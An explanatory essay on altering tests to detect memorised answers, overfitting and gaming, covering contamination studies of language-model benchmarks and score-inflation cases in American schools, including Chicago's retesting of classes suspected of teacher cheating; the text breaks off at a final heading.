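# Changing the test to catch memorised answers and gaming

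## Why evaluators change a test and what a lower score can show

A test samples a skill. An examiner who wants to know whether a pupil can do arithmetic cannot set every possible sum, so she sets twenty questions (the items of the test) and infers from the answers how the pupil would do on the rest. The inference holds only if whatever helped the pupil answer those twenty would also help her answer others like them. Often it would not, because pupils get hold of answers, schools drill the kind of question that comes up every year, and a computer program that learns from much of the public internet may well have encountered the test there.

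To check for memorised answers and gaming, evaluators change the test and see whether the score holds. In an interview with Education Week (2008), the Harvard education researcher Daniel Koretz said that students have made real gains if they can cope with "unfamiliar particulars", a phrase he credited to Audrey Qualls. If they improve only on familiar material, he said, that is score inflation. But a lower score on the changed test could mean either that the learner had a false advantage on the original or that the new version is just harder.

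### Four sources of false success

In the simplest case, the learner already knows the answers from having seen the test items or close copies of them. A pupil may have seen a leaked paper. A language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous quantities of it, may have been trained on text that contained the test items, either exact or reworded. This is usually called contamination.

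Pupils can practise for a test's predictable patterns even if none of its questions have leaked. If the geometry question always shows a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, a pupil can memorise those lengths without learning Pythagoras' theorem. This is overfitting, which means learning patterns specific to the training material or to one test, so that performance does not carry over to new cases.

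Choosing a program by its test score can inflate that score even if the program learned nothing from the test. Suppose a developer trains fifty versions of a program, runs them all on one benchmark (a standard public test) and keeps the best. The winner is probably a good version, but it also got lucky on those particular items, and that luck won't carry over to others. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), who present *ConStat*, a method for detecting inflated scores, object that defining contamination only as leaked items leaves out this case.

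Another possibility is exploited marking, or gaming, in which the learner satisfies the person or program marking the test without doing the task. A pupil does this on a small scale by picking the longest option after noticing that it is usually right.

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, is the classic example of a test whose conditions gave away the answers. He appeared to read numbers and do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. With number cards, the horse was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when nobody present did. He got 29 of 31 sums right in the first condition and 3 of 31 in the second. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or strange surroundings could not explain the difference. The horse stopped tapping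 when he saw a tiny upward jerk of the questioner's head. His owner made this movement without knowing it, so the test gave a false result even though he wasn't cheating.

### Alteration for the occasion and planned rotation

An alteration is ad hoc when an evaluator makes it for the occasion, once a test has become familiar or a score looks suspicious. Exam boards, by contrast, routinely rotate parallel forms, which are versions of a test that have different items but follow the same plan and are meant to be equally hard.

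Alternate forms of a test are meant to be equally difficult but seldom are. Levine (1955), in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms*, counted two parallel forms as equated when a single group of examinees has the same mean and standard deviation on both, and found test construction too imprecise to achieve this. Exam boards therefore adjust the scores afterwards. Kolen (1988) explained that without this adjustment, a student who sat the easier form would have an unfair advantage. When different people sit each form, the board must also distinguish a harder paper from a weaker group, so it puts a few identical anchor items in both. If this year's candidates match last year's on the anchors but do worse on everything else, the rest of the paper is probably harder. Some universities take rotation further and draw each student's problem from an item pool.

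An evaluator who alters a test ad hoc usually has not tried out the variants on a neutral group, and cannot use the original items as anchors, because they are the ones under suspicion. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats a contaminated item as a broken anchor, because it is easier for models that memorised it than for equally able models that did not. Leaked anchors make the new candidates look abler than they are, so the unfamiliar items look harder than they are, and adjusting for that apparent difficulty raises everyone's score.

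The advantage of the ad hoc test is surprise. Parallel forms share a plan, so a school that has worked out the plan can drill for every form at once.

### How deep the alteration goes

Some changes alter a test more deeply than others. Here is an invented multiple-choice item: "A box holds 12 pencils. Maria buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The options are 27, 39, 48 and 57, and the answer is 39.

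| What changes | The altered item | Answer | What can still produce a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or order | "Maria gives friends 9 pencils from the 4 boxes she bought. Each box holds 12. How many does she keep?" Same options, in a new order | 39 | Memory of the answer |
| Numbers and answer | "A box holds 15 pencils. Maria buys 6 boxes and gives away 8 pencils. How many has she left?" New options | 82 | A recipe: multiply the first two numbers, subtract the third |
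| The whole problem | "Sam has 50 stickers. He fills 3 pages with 14 stickers each. How many are left over?" New options | 8 | Tricks with the answer options |
| Format, conditions or marking | The original question without options. The pupil writes out the working, and a teacher marks it | 39 | Memory of the answer together with its working |

The last row differs from the row above it in kind, not just in strength. Removing the answer options prevents guessing tricks but not the recall of memorised answers, so an evaluator who suspects both problems has to make a change that addresses each.

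Dekoninck and colleagues similarly sort contamination in language models by how far the inflated performance generalises. In the worst kind, the inflation disappears when someone rewords the item. In a milder kind, it survives rewording but disappears on new items of the same type. In the mildest kind, it disappears only on a different test of the same task. They add that this last result needs careful interpretation, since even small differences between two tests can change a score.

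Rewording test items can leave much of the gain from a leak undetected. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained four small language models on the published wording of 100 items from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems, and kept 100 other items out of the training for comparison. The leak raised accuracy by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. An evaluator who compared scores on the two wordings would have detected only about 6 points of the gain. One of the four models gained 18 points from the leak and still did slightly better on the rewordings. The estimate that rewording misses 76% of the gain is uncertain, with an interval from 50% to 113%, and a deliberate, concentrated leak into small models may not resemble accidental leaks into large ones. But finding no gap after rewording is weak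 evidence that a model was not trained on the test items.

The mechanism is clearer in Opoku and Banahene's second experiment, which tested one model on ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. The rewrites changed each question but kept the answer options word for word. After a leak, accuracy rose 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites, because both contained the memorised answer. When they reworded the options as well, the leak raised accuracy by only 24 points.

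The drawback of altering a test deeply is that every change can also make it easier or harder. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, 1,000 additions in seven wordings each. "Find the sum of" was the easiest wording and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values" the hardest, though the number of digits mattered much more. They then trained the model on some of the additions. At several digit lengths, it did better on unseen additions in one wording than on training additions in another. An unlucky choice of variant can therefore hide contamination or make a clean model look contaminated. Later work on language models scores variants on both fidelity to the original and resistance to contamination.

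### Altering the test while learning is still going on

All of these changes come after learning is over, so they leave the learner as it is and show the evaluator whether its success was false. Changes made during learning are meant to stop false success from forming. If the items or the marking keep changing while the learner trains, a memorised answer soon stops being rewarded. Xiao and Cheng make this distinction for language models. They class it as prevention, rather than detection, when evaluators refresh test items faster than training data can catch up.

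A learner can pick up the pattern of changes meant to prevent memorisation, so a claim of real skill still needs a holdout, meaning items kept back from the learner and used only to verify the score. The effect of varied training can also be hard to interpret. In another experiment, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues trained Llama 2 either on four wordings of each addition problem or on one wording repeated four times, then tested it on wordings that neither group had used. Average accuracy was 61.4% after varied training and 71.0% after repetition, but these averages cannot show why repetition led to the higher score. The researchers interpret the result as a stronger contaminating effect from repetition, but they also suggest that a fixed wording let the model concentrate on addition itself, which would be a gain in skill.

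### From a lower score to an estimate of inflation

Write *O* for the suspect learner's score on the original test and *V* for its score on the variants. The score gap is

G = O − V.

Part of that gap is inflation, the share of the original score that reflects knowledge of the particular test. Call it *I*. The rest is the difficulty shift, *D*, the drop the same learner would have shown with no false advantage:

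G = I + D.

Nobody can observe *D* directly, because it concerns a version of the learner that does not exist. The evaluator borrows it from a reference group, learners who she believes never saw or gamed the original. If they score *o* on the original and *v* on the variants, the estimate becomes

I = (O − V) − (o − v).

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The subtraction can change an evaluator's conclusion. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, Xiao and Cheng report that clean models lost about 21 points when the items were reworded. Some deliberately contaminated models lost no more than that. An evaluator who looked only at the raw drop would have concluded that all of these models were contaminated.

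In an invented example, a suspect model answers 1,000 pairs of items, each an original and its variant. It scores 88% on the originals and 79% on the variants. It gets both items right in 740 pairs, both wrong in 70, only the original right in 140 and only the variant right in 50. The gap is (140 − 50) / 1,000, or 9 percentage points.

Some of that could be chance. Because the items come in pairs, only the 190 that changed sides push the gap one way or the other, and the paired standard error is

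√(140 + 50 − (140 − 50)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0135,

or about 1.35 points. (Two unrelated sets of 1,000 items would have given about 1.65.) A 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from roughly 6.4 to 11.6 points, and chance alone is a poor explanation. Now suppose the reference models fall by 4 points on the same variants. That leaves about 5 points of inflation. The 4 points are an estimate too. If they carry an independent standard error of 1 point, the interval around the 5 stretches from about 1.7 to 8.3.

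Harder wording will have caused some of the 140 losses, and 50 other items changed from wrong to right, so 140 is not a count of memorised answers. Evaluators also can't tell from the 5-point drop alone which source of false success produced it.

The estimate also assumes that the change in difficulty is the same for both groups, which the arithmetic cannot check. A clumsy rewording might lower a weak model's score but not a strong one's. Dekoninck and colleagues loosen this assumption by fitting a curve through the scores of many reference models, which predicts a model's score on the original test from its score on the altered one. In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the original test and 60% on the altered test, a gap of 12 points. The curve predicts that a model scoring 60% on the altered test should score 37% on the original, so the altered test was easier and the estimated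 inflation is 35 points.

Scores must also be far enough below the maximum for a difference to show. A model that would score 95% without having seen the answers can gain at most 5 points from knowing them all, and a reference group near the top on both versions will show hardly any shift even if the variants are harder. Opoku and Banahene reached this limit on ARC. Their model answered all 100 leaked items correctly, so they could conclude only that the leak added at least 49 points.

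Finally, the reference group has to be clean. If 2 of the 4 points in the invented example came from contamination among the reference models, the suspect's true inflation would be 7 points, not 5. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that risk because the error understates the suspect's inflation, which makes a false accusation less likely. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes reference models that are older than the benchmark or have verifiably clean training text. Such models can be scarce. In one collection of 12 models, Xiao and Cheng found no clean reference for 9 of 11 benchmarks. In a larger collection of 69, the only clean models were a handful of old, weak ones, and on GSM8K the estimated effect changed sign depending on the averaging method. The cleanest reference models may be the least like the suspect, which again casts doubt on the assumption of an equal shift.

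Opoku and Banahene use reference items instead of reference learners. They write new problems, keep them private, and measure how much rewording them changes the same model's score. They then add a margin in case rewording affects scores on the public items differently. This makes the method less sensitive. With 200 audited items, a small private bank and a margin of 2 points, their rule for declaring an advantage detected a planted 10-point advantage in 5% of simulated audits on GSM8K and 11% on ARC.

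## A school district tested again with its old test

In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered why pupils in his state kept scoring above the national average on standardised tests when the state did badly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that all of them reported above-average scores in elementary school. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a radio show's fictional town where all the children are above average. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) lists the causes Cannell suspected, including cheating by school staff, lax test security, out-of-date national averages and teaching to the test.

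State averages were not enough to separate those causes. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) gave pupils in a single school district other tests in the same subjects. The district's own test had a reputation for high stakes, meaning its results mattered a good deal to school administrators and staff. The researchers said they expected to find inflated scores.

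### Two commercial tests and a scale in school months

The district was large, urban and poor. In the median school of the sample, three-quarters of the third-graders received free lunches. The district bought commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. It used one test, which the researchers call Test C, until the spring of 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. The researchers promised not to identify the district. Another of their main sites had withdrawn weeks before testing because of the political risk of being identified.

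The published scores were grade equivalents. A test publisher gives the test to a national sample, the norm group, and works out the typical score at each point in the school year. The school year is counted as ten months, so a grade equivalent of 3.7 is the typical score in the seventh month of third grade. The district tested in spring, when 3.7 was the national median for third-graders. A third-grader with a 4.3 did as well on the test as a typical pupil three months into fourth grade would have done. A third-grade test hardly covers fourth-grade mathematics, so a 4.3 doesn't mean she had learned it.

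In 1990 the researchers picked whole classes at random and divided the schools at random into groups. One group, 840 pupils in 36 schools, took Test C, which their schools had dropped four years earlier. Other groups took a parallel form of Test B or a test written for the study. The classes that took Test C did slightly better on Test B than the rest of their schools, so the researchers adjusted the schools' Test C medians to allow for this.

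### Gains that appeared on one test only

| Median school, in grade equivalents | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986, official | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987, official | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990, official | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 | 3.4 |
| The same Test C results on newer norms | 3.7 | just above 3.1 |

Published mathematics scores fell when the new test was introduced, then recovered fully. On the old test, however, the median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level. Even that score was inflated, because the publisher had set the norms for Test C seven years before those for Test B. On newer norms, the score was 3.7, six months below the official result for the same year.

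The district had also scored 3.7 in 1987, when Test B was new. So third-graders in 1990 did about as well on an unfamiliar test as third-graders had in 1987, and the six months of progress in between showed up only on the test that the schools were preparing for. The exact match is partly luck, since the children and the tests were different. The 1986 score was probably inflated as well, since Test C was then the one that counted.

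Some schools had much larger gaps between the two tests than the medians show. One scored three years and three months lower on Test C than on Test B, and five of the 36 scored at least a year lower. Only five did better on Test C, none by more than about three months.

The reading results are harder to interpret. The median school gained one month on Test B between 1987 and 1990, and on comparable norms it did as well on Test C as on Test B. That fits the inflation account, because scores that had barely risen had little inflation in them, but it isn't much evidence for it. The reading score on Test C was still four months lower than in 1986. The median school did about two months worse in vocabulary on Test C than on Test B.

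### New questions of the same kind and questions of another kind

The stronger evidence comes from pupils who each took Test B in the district's own session and a second test from the researchers. The table gives their national percentile ranks, meaning the percentage of the norm group that each pupil outscored.

| Second test | What differed from Test B | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
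| Parallel form of Test B | The questions | 78 → 78 | 57 → 55 |
| Alternative test | The format, with the same content | 61 → 46 | 42 → 35 |
| Test C, on newer norms | The publisher's choice and style of questions | 67 → 51 | 42 → 38 |

The alternative test covered the content of Test B but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. The researchers assumed that any pupil would find these formats harder, so they equated the alternative test to Test B using a reference group of pupils in two other districts, neither of which normally used Test B. This adjusted for the difference in difficulty. The remaining gap was 15 percentile points in mathematics, or seven school months, and 7 percentile points in reading.

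Pupils did just as well on the parallel form, where the questions were new, as on Test B. They should have done worse if teachers had drilled the questions on Test B or somebody had leaked the answers. Their advantage carried over to unseen questions, as long as those questions looked like the ones on Test B. In the terms used earlier, this is overfitting to a test rather than contamination by its items.

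*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes two kinds of preparation that inflate scores. Reallocation means spending more time on topics that the test covers and less on topics it leaves out. Coaching means training pupils in incidental details of the test, such as its format or the usual style of its graphs. The alternative test had the same topics as Test B, so coaching explains the 15 points much better than reallocation does. Test C kept the multiple-choice format but sampled mathematics differently, so its 16 points could come from either.

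Shepard gave the team's interpretation a few months later in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* She mainly blamed extensive practice on the kinds of question that appeared on the test, in exactly the same format, rather than blatant cheating. In a survey she cites, 68% of teachers in high-stakes districts said they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the school year.

Shepard later gave an example of such practice in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). Pupils had to circle one-third of three ice cream cones on a third-grade test, and the district's practice sheet had the same task with three umbrellas. She wrote that many children who learn fractions only this way cannot circle two-thirds of three cones, let alone two-thirds of nine sticks. She also cites a randomised experiment by Marilyn Koczor, who trained pupils to convert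 Roman numerals to Arabic ones or the reverse, but never both. Pupils tested in the direction they had not practised scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

An evaluator in this district could have reworded Test B, changed its numbers or replaced every question with a new one written to the same plan, and found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem only when they changed the format or used another publisher's test. Changing the feature that teachers have been drilling matters more than how many questions an evaluator replaces.

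The argument relies heavily on the parallel form, which only about 135 pupils took. These pupils were also unusually good at mathematics, scoring at the 78th percentile on Test B, compared with the 61st and 67th for the other two groups. If some weaker schools had drilled actual test questions, this sample could easily have missed it.

### Motivation, norms and a changing population

Children might have tried less hard on a researcher's test that didn't count. This was the team's biggest worry and their main reason for including the parallel form, which didn't count either. Scores on the parallel form held up, so lack of effort probably did not cause the other gaps. But pupils took it a few weeks after Test B, and the extra practice may have raised their scores just enough to hide a loss of effort or some drilling of specific questions. Koretz and colleagues concede that they cannot separate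 these three effects. Bored pupils might also give up sooner on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, but that can't explain the equally large gap on Test C.

Norms can also create a false gap, because a score looks better against an older, weaker norm group. To avoid this, the researchers converted the Test C scores to norms set within a year of those for Test B. The two publishers could still have used norm groups of different ability, but a generally abler group for Test C would have lowered the district's standing in reading as well as mathematics, and its standing in reading barely changed.

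Scores would also have fallen if the district had taken in more disadvantaged children after 1986. Minority enrolment in the typical school changed by less than 2 percentage points, although changes at individual schools ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 23. Schools where it grew tended to have larger drops on Test C, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.31. That may explain why scores fell further in some schools than in others, but it cannot explain the fall across the whole district, whose make-up had hardly changed. Changes in enrolment also don't affect the comparisons in which the same children took both tests.

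The team had expected scores to be more inflated in schools with many poor or minority pupils, but found almost no relationship between the share of either group and the change on Test C.

### Kentucky's official gains

Kentucky offered a check on a whole state. It promised money to teachers in schools that improved on its test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject at every level of schooling, with the largest in reading and mathematics. But teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge or skills.

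Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the improvement was real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (1998). Researchers usually check such gains against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and that schools have little reason to teach to. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), Koretz, Jennings and colleagues list the Kentucky study among several that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. They also cite a review by Hambleton and others of fourth-grade reading in Kentucky, where state test scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and NAEP scores did not rise.

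Some real improvement may have followed. Kentucky's NAEP reading score rose between 1994 and 1998, and critics asked whether this was only because the state had excluded more pupils with disabilities from the later test. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that a researcher looked at how similar pupils had done on the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. Scores can be inflated even when pupils have learned something, so a ratio of gains doesn't mean that they learned nothing.

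These comparisons are less precise than the 1991 experiment. When scores rise faster on a state test than on NAEP, an evaluator has reason to suspect the state test, but cannot tell from the difference alone whether teachers leaked questions, drilled a format or dropped topics.

### Phelps's objection

Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, thinks that lax security, not high stakes, explains the Lake Wobegon effect. He points out that most of the tests in Cannell's survey carried no legal consequences. Schools often gave them without outside supervision, and staff could look at the questions beforehand. Tests that decided whether a pupil graduated usually had much tighter security.

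Part of this disagreement is over what "high-stakes" means. Shepard and her colleagues counted a test as high-stakes if newspapers used it to rank schools. Phelps reserves the term for tests with consequences written into law or regulation, such as a withheld diploma or a lost job. But he agrees that administrators inflated scores to avoid embarrassment, so he accepts that pressure can corrupt a test even when the stakes are low by his definition.

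His complaints about the 1991 study are more specific. It was a conference paper of preliminary findings from one site, it never appeared in a scholarly journal, and nobody can repeat it without knowing the district and the tests. The researchers didn't say what the stakes were. He also sees no reason why two tests from different publishers should give the same result, especially after four years in which the curriculum may have changed.

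The researchers' parallel form provides the best evidence that security breaches did not raise the official scores on Test B. If staff had leaked the questions, allowed extra time or corrected pupils' answers (as some Chicago teachers did), the official scores should have been higher than those on the parallel form, but they weren't. This reasoning would fail if teachers had also obtained the parallel form, a possibility that Koretz and colleagues do not discuss.

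Phelps uses the same result to criticise the study. He argues that pupils usually try harder when a test counts, so equal scores suggest that Test B had no real stakes. But the pressure could have fallen on teachers and principals without affecting the children, since eight-year-olds have little reason to care about their school's published median.

Phelps's own figures don't establish that security was the cause either. He ran a regression on the 20 states with enough data and found no clear relationship between security and inflation (p = 0.61, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). The estimate linked tighter security to slightly more inflation, the opposite of what Cannell's theory predicts. Phelps admits that this is a weak test of the theory, because a state with several tests could have described the security of any one of them. The regression is no better as a test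 of the rival theory, because it records whether a state had a high-stakes test, which was hardly ever the test with the inflated scores.

Phelps's point about content is harder to dismiss, at least for Test C. If the district had sensibly decided to teach some topics earlier and others later, a test built around the old order would make its pupils look worse than they were. This criticism doesn't apply to the alternative test, because its content matched Test B. The objection reflects a disagreement about what a mathematics score is for. Koretz and colleagues say that the public cares about mathematics broadly defined. Phelps replies that nobody can teach all of it, and that parents would be content with any coherent curriculum. He thinks a pupil who has learned what her district chose to teach hasn't gained a false advantage by not learning the rest.

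The district's identity remains secret, so the 1991 figures have to be taken on trust. Later work on named states makes them easier to believe. Besides Kentucky, RAND studied Texas's statewide test in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, and Shepard wrote in 2003 that Texas pupils had made real progress on NAEP, though more slowly than on the state's own test. The testing profession has come to agree with Koretz that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify using that test to hold schools to account. Its handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), calls his case convincing.

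### Audit items inside the official test

Replacing a corrupted test with a new one only starts the corruption again. Koretz made this point in Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) and warned that tests built around practical tasks might be worse, because they contain so few tasks that one odd result has a large effect. He suggested tracking scores on a second test that nobody teaches to. NAEP is one such test, but it covers only three grades and not every year, it uses a different scale from the state tests, and pupils may not try hard on it.

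Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting the check inside the official test. They treat a score ζ as a function of many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on, which include knowledge of topics and also ease with a type of graph or question. The weight that the test gives to element *i* is

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ,

or how much the score rises when a pupil improves slightly on that element alone. Each element also has an inference weight, its importance to what people conclude from the score. Scores become inflated when teaching follows the test's weights and these differ from the inference weights. On one state test, for example, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's curriculum warranted, because the algebra questions kept using it incidentally.

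A self-monitoring assessment mixes ordinary questions with audit items that depart from the test's usual patterns. Some cover neglected content, and others cover familiar content in an unfamiliar style. For example, an audit item on Pythagoras' theorem might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number, to catch pupils who have only memorised the 3-4-5 triangle. The audit items have to keep changing, or teachers will learn to coach for them too.

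Koretz, Jennings and colleagues were able to try this in New York, where scores were almost certainly inflated. The average score on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test had risen nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP score had in four, and officials had publicly called the state results misleading. The researchers first put audit items into a separate trial of new questions, then into the official test, with at most four on each form. When the state began testing parts of its curriculum it had not tested before, they used the questions on those parts for a third study.

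Lower scores on the audit items were not enough to show score inflation, because those items might have been harder. The researchers therefore looked at which pupils had the widest gaps between their scores on ordinary and audit items. Schools have most to gain from coaching children who scored just below the pass mark the year before, since a few extra marks will turn a fail into a pass. In many of the trials, the gap was related to having scored just below the mark and to poverty in the school. Other trials found no such pattern. Each pupil answered so few audit items that the trials could easily have missed a real effect, and they were not designed to measure how inflated the scores were.

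## Chicago classrooms retested on suspicion of cheating

In Chicago, some school staff were tampering with the test, and giving a second version under tight security was a good way to find out where. Leaked questions and doctored answer sheets probably did not cause the score inflation that Koretz and colleagues had reported ten years earlier, in 1991.

Chicago's public schools gave the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics, every May. From 1996 the results had serious consequences. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and could dismiss or reassign the staff if the school didn't improve. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade who scored below a minimum had to attend summer school, and many then repeated the year.

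Test security was poor. The papers reached schools a week or two early. After the test, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an easy chance to change answers. The district also reused old versions of the test. In 2001, Education Week reported a complaint from nine testing and education experts that Chicago had already given that spring's version six times in six years.

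### Two signals in the answer sheets

The economists Brian Jacob of Harvard and Steven Levitt of the University of Chicago looked for tampering in the district's records from 1993 to 2000, which included every pupil's answer to every question. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they combined two signals, because either one alone could have an innocent explanation.

One signal is a gain that vanishes. A child whose teacher corrected her answers has learned nothing from it, so she should gain little the following year, or even fall back. A child who had a good teacher should keep much of what she gained. In one suspect class, pupils gained 1.7 grade equivalents on average, when a typical year's gain is 1.0, and their scores fell the year after. To measure this, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain among all classes in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the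 largest. They followed the same pupils into the next year and computed

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

A hypothetical class whose gain ranks at 0.97 this year and 0.05 the next has a SCORE of 0.94 + 0.90, or 1.84 out of a possible 2. If its gain the next year had ranked in the middle, at 0.50, the SCORE would have been only 1.19.

The other signal is an unlikely pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions on many pupils' sheets. To detect this, Jacob and Levitt used each pupil's background and other test scores to estimate how likely the pupil was to choose each possible answer to each question. They then searched every combination of pupils and consecutive questions for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. It isn't odd for ten bright pupils all to get the first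 five questions right, since those are usually easy, but it looks very odd when fifteen pupils in a weak class all get the last five right.

A more careful cheat would avoid leaving a block of identical answers, so Jacob and Levitt also measured how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right. They ranked each class on all four measures and added the squares of the ranks.

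Across most classes, suspicious answers and extreme swings in score were almost unrelated, but extreme swings were much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred in between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes on any one test, and in between 3.4% and 5.6% on at least one of the four tests. They had to assume that, without cheating, the weak relationship seen in ordinary classes would have held among the most suspicious ones. As a check, they shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, and the excess disappeared.

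The method misses a lot of cheating. When the researchers altered real answer sheets, correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the change only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught somewhat more than half the cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes whose teachers had achieved that same larger gain honestly.

### The retest of 2002

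Chicago already retested about a hundred classes a year. It had once chosen most of them at random, but more recently it had chosen the classes with the largest gains, which is hard on good teachers. The Chicago Reporter, a local news outlet, described a principal who wrote an angry letter because the district had audited one of his teachers three years in a row and confirmed her class's high gains every time.

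Arne Duncan, the head of the district, had read the work of the economists Jacob and Levitt and invited them to help choose classes to retest in spring 2002. They report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) that the budget allowed at most 120 classes, although they estimated that about 200 cheated each year. The next year's scores did not exist yet, so they relied on that year's gains and the answer patterns. The retest in effect supplied the follow-up score within weeks instead of a year.

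Specially trained staff from the district's accountability office gave the retest three to four weeks after the official test. They used a different version of the Iowa test and guarded the answer sheets closely. The district retested 117 classes in five groups. The table shows each group's average gain since spring 2001 on the official test, then the change from the official test to the retest. Both are in the test's standard score points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

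| Group | Classes | Reading: gain, then change on retest | Mathematics: gain, then change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8, then −16.2 | 30.0, then −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | 16.6, then −8.8 | 17.3, then −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip-offs | 4 | 26.2, then −6.8 | not retested |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 17 | 20.6, then +0.5 | 28.8, then −3.3 |
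| Chosen at random from the rest | 24 | 14.5, then −2.3 (both subjects combined) | 14.5, then −2.3 (both subjects combined) |

In the classes with large gains and suspicious answers, reading scores fell by more than a year's worth of progress in under a month. Judged by the retest, their progress since 2001 was about average for the city. The classes with suspicious answers but no large gains made the least progress, roughly half a normal year's worth in each subject. Jacob and Levitt had predicted this, reasoning that some bad teachers cheat to hide how little their pupils have learned.

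### Why the honest gains matter

Scores can fall on a retest even if nobody cheated on the first test. Low effort is a possible explanation here too, since the staff who gave the retest had instructions to stress that it would not affect the children in any way. Before the 2002 experiment, the district's accountability chief told the Chicago Reporter that pupils rarely did as well on a retest, because unfamiliar adults turned up and the children got upset and nervous.

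The randomly chosen classes were also retested by strangers, with no stakes and on a different version of the test, and they lost only 2.3 points. That gives an idea of how much these conditions matter. But these classes had made ordinary gains, so they are a poor comparison for classes picked because their gains were huge.

Classes chosen for their large gains will score lower on average in a retest even if every teacher was honest, because of regression to the mean. A class's score depends partly on luck, such as good guesses, a reading passage on a familiar subject or a morning when nobody was ill. Many of the classes with the largest gains were lucky on the first test, and their luck will not usually repeat. If 10 points of a 30-point gain were luck, an honest class would lose about 10 points on the retest, nearly as much as the suspect classes lost in mathematics.

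That is why the 17 classes with large gains and ordinary answers are the decisive comparison. They too had large gains to lose, and they too sat a retest that didn't count. In the notation used earlier, they are the reference group. Subtracting their change from that of the classes with large gains and suspicious answers gives

Reading: I = 16.2 − (−0.5) = 16.7 points

Mathematics: I = 10.7 − 3.3 = 7.4 points.

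The two groups are most comparable in mathematics, where they had gained almost the same amount on the official test (30.0 and 28.8), so regression to the mean should have lowered their scores about equally. The suspect classes still lost 7.4 points more, equivalent to half a school year.

In reading, the suspect classes had initially gained 8 points more, so their scores may also have owed more to luck, which would not carry over to the retest. In Jacob and Levitt's regressions, each extra point of initial gain went with a further fall of about 0.2 points on the retest among classes with equally suspicious answers. At that rate, the 8-point difference would account for less than 2 of the 16.7 points. Even that may be an overestimate, because the relationship almost disappeared when they looked only at classes they did not suspect.

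The averages were not the result of a few extreme classes. Among classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, the largest fall in reading was 7 points. More than 80% of the classes with large gains and suspicious answers fell further than that, and one fell by 54 points, about three and a half years' progress.

The mathematics results are less clear, partly because the test had three sections and a class suspected on one usually retook all three. Choosing classes partly for their large gains also meant that the innocent classes caught were likely to be those whose pupils had really improved. That may be why the suspect group still showed above-average progress in mathematics after the retest.

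The retest also allowed Jacob and Levitt to check their signs of cheating. Blocks of identical answers were weak predictors of a fall in scores, although they look like strong evidence. The best predictor was a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Scores in classes in the top 1% on that measure fell by about 10 points more than in others, after allowing for the other three measures.

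### From a false score to a guilty person

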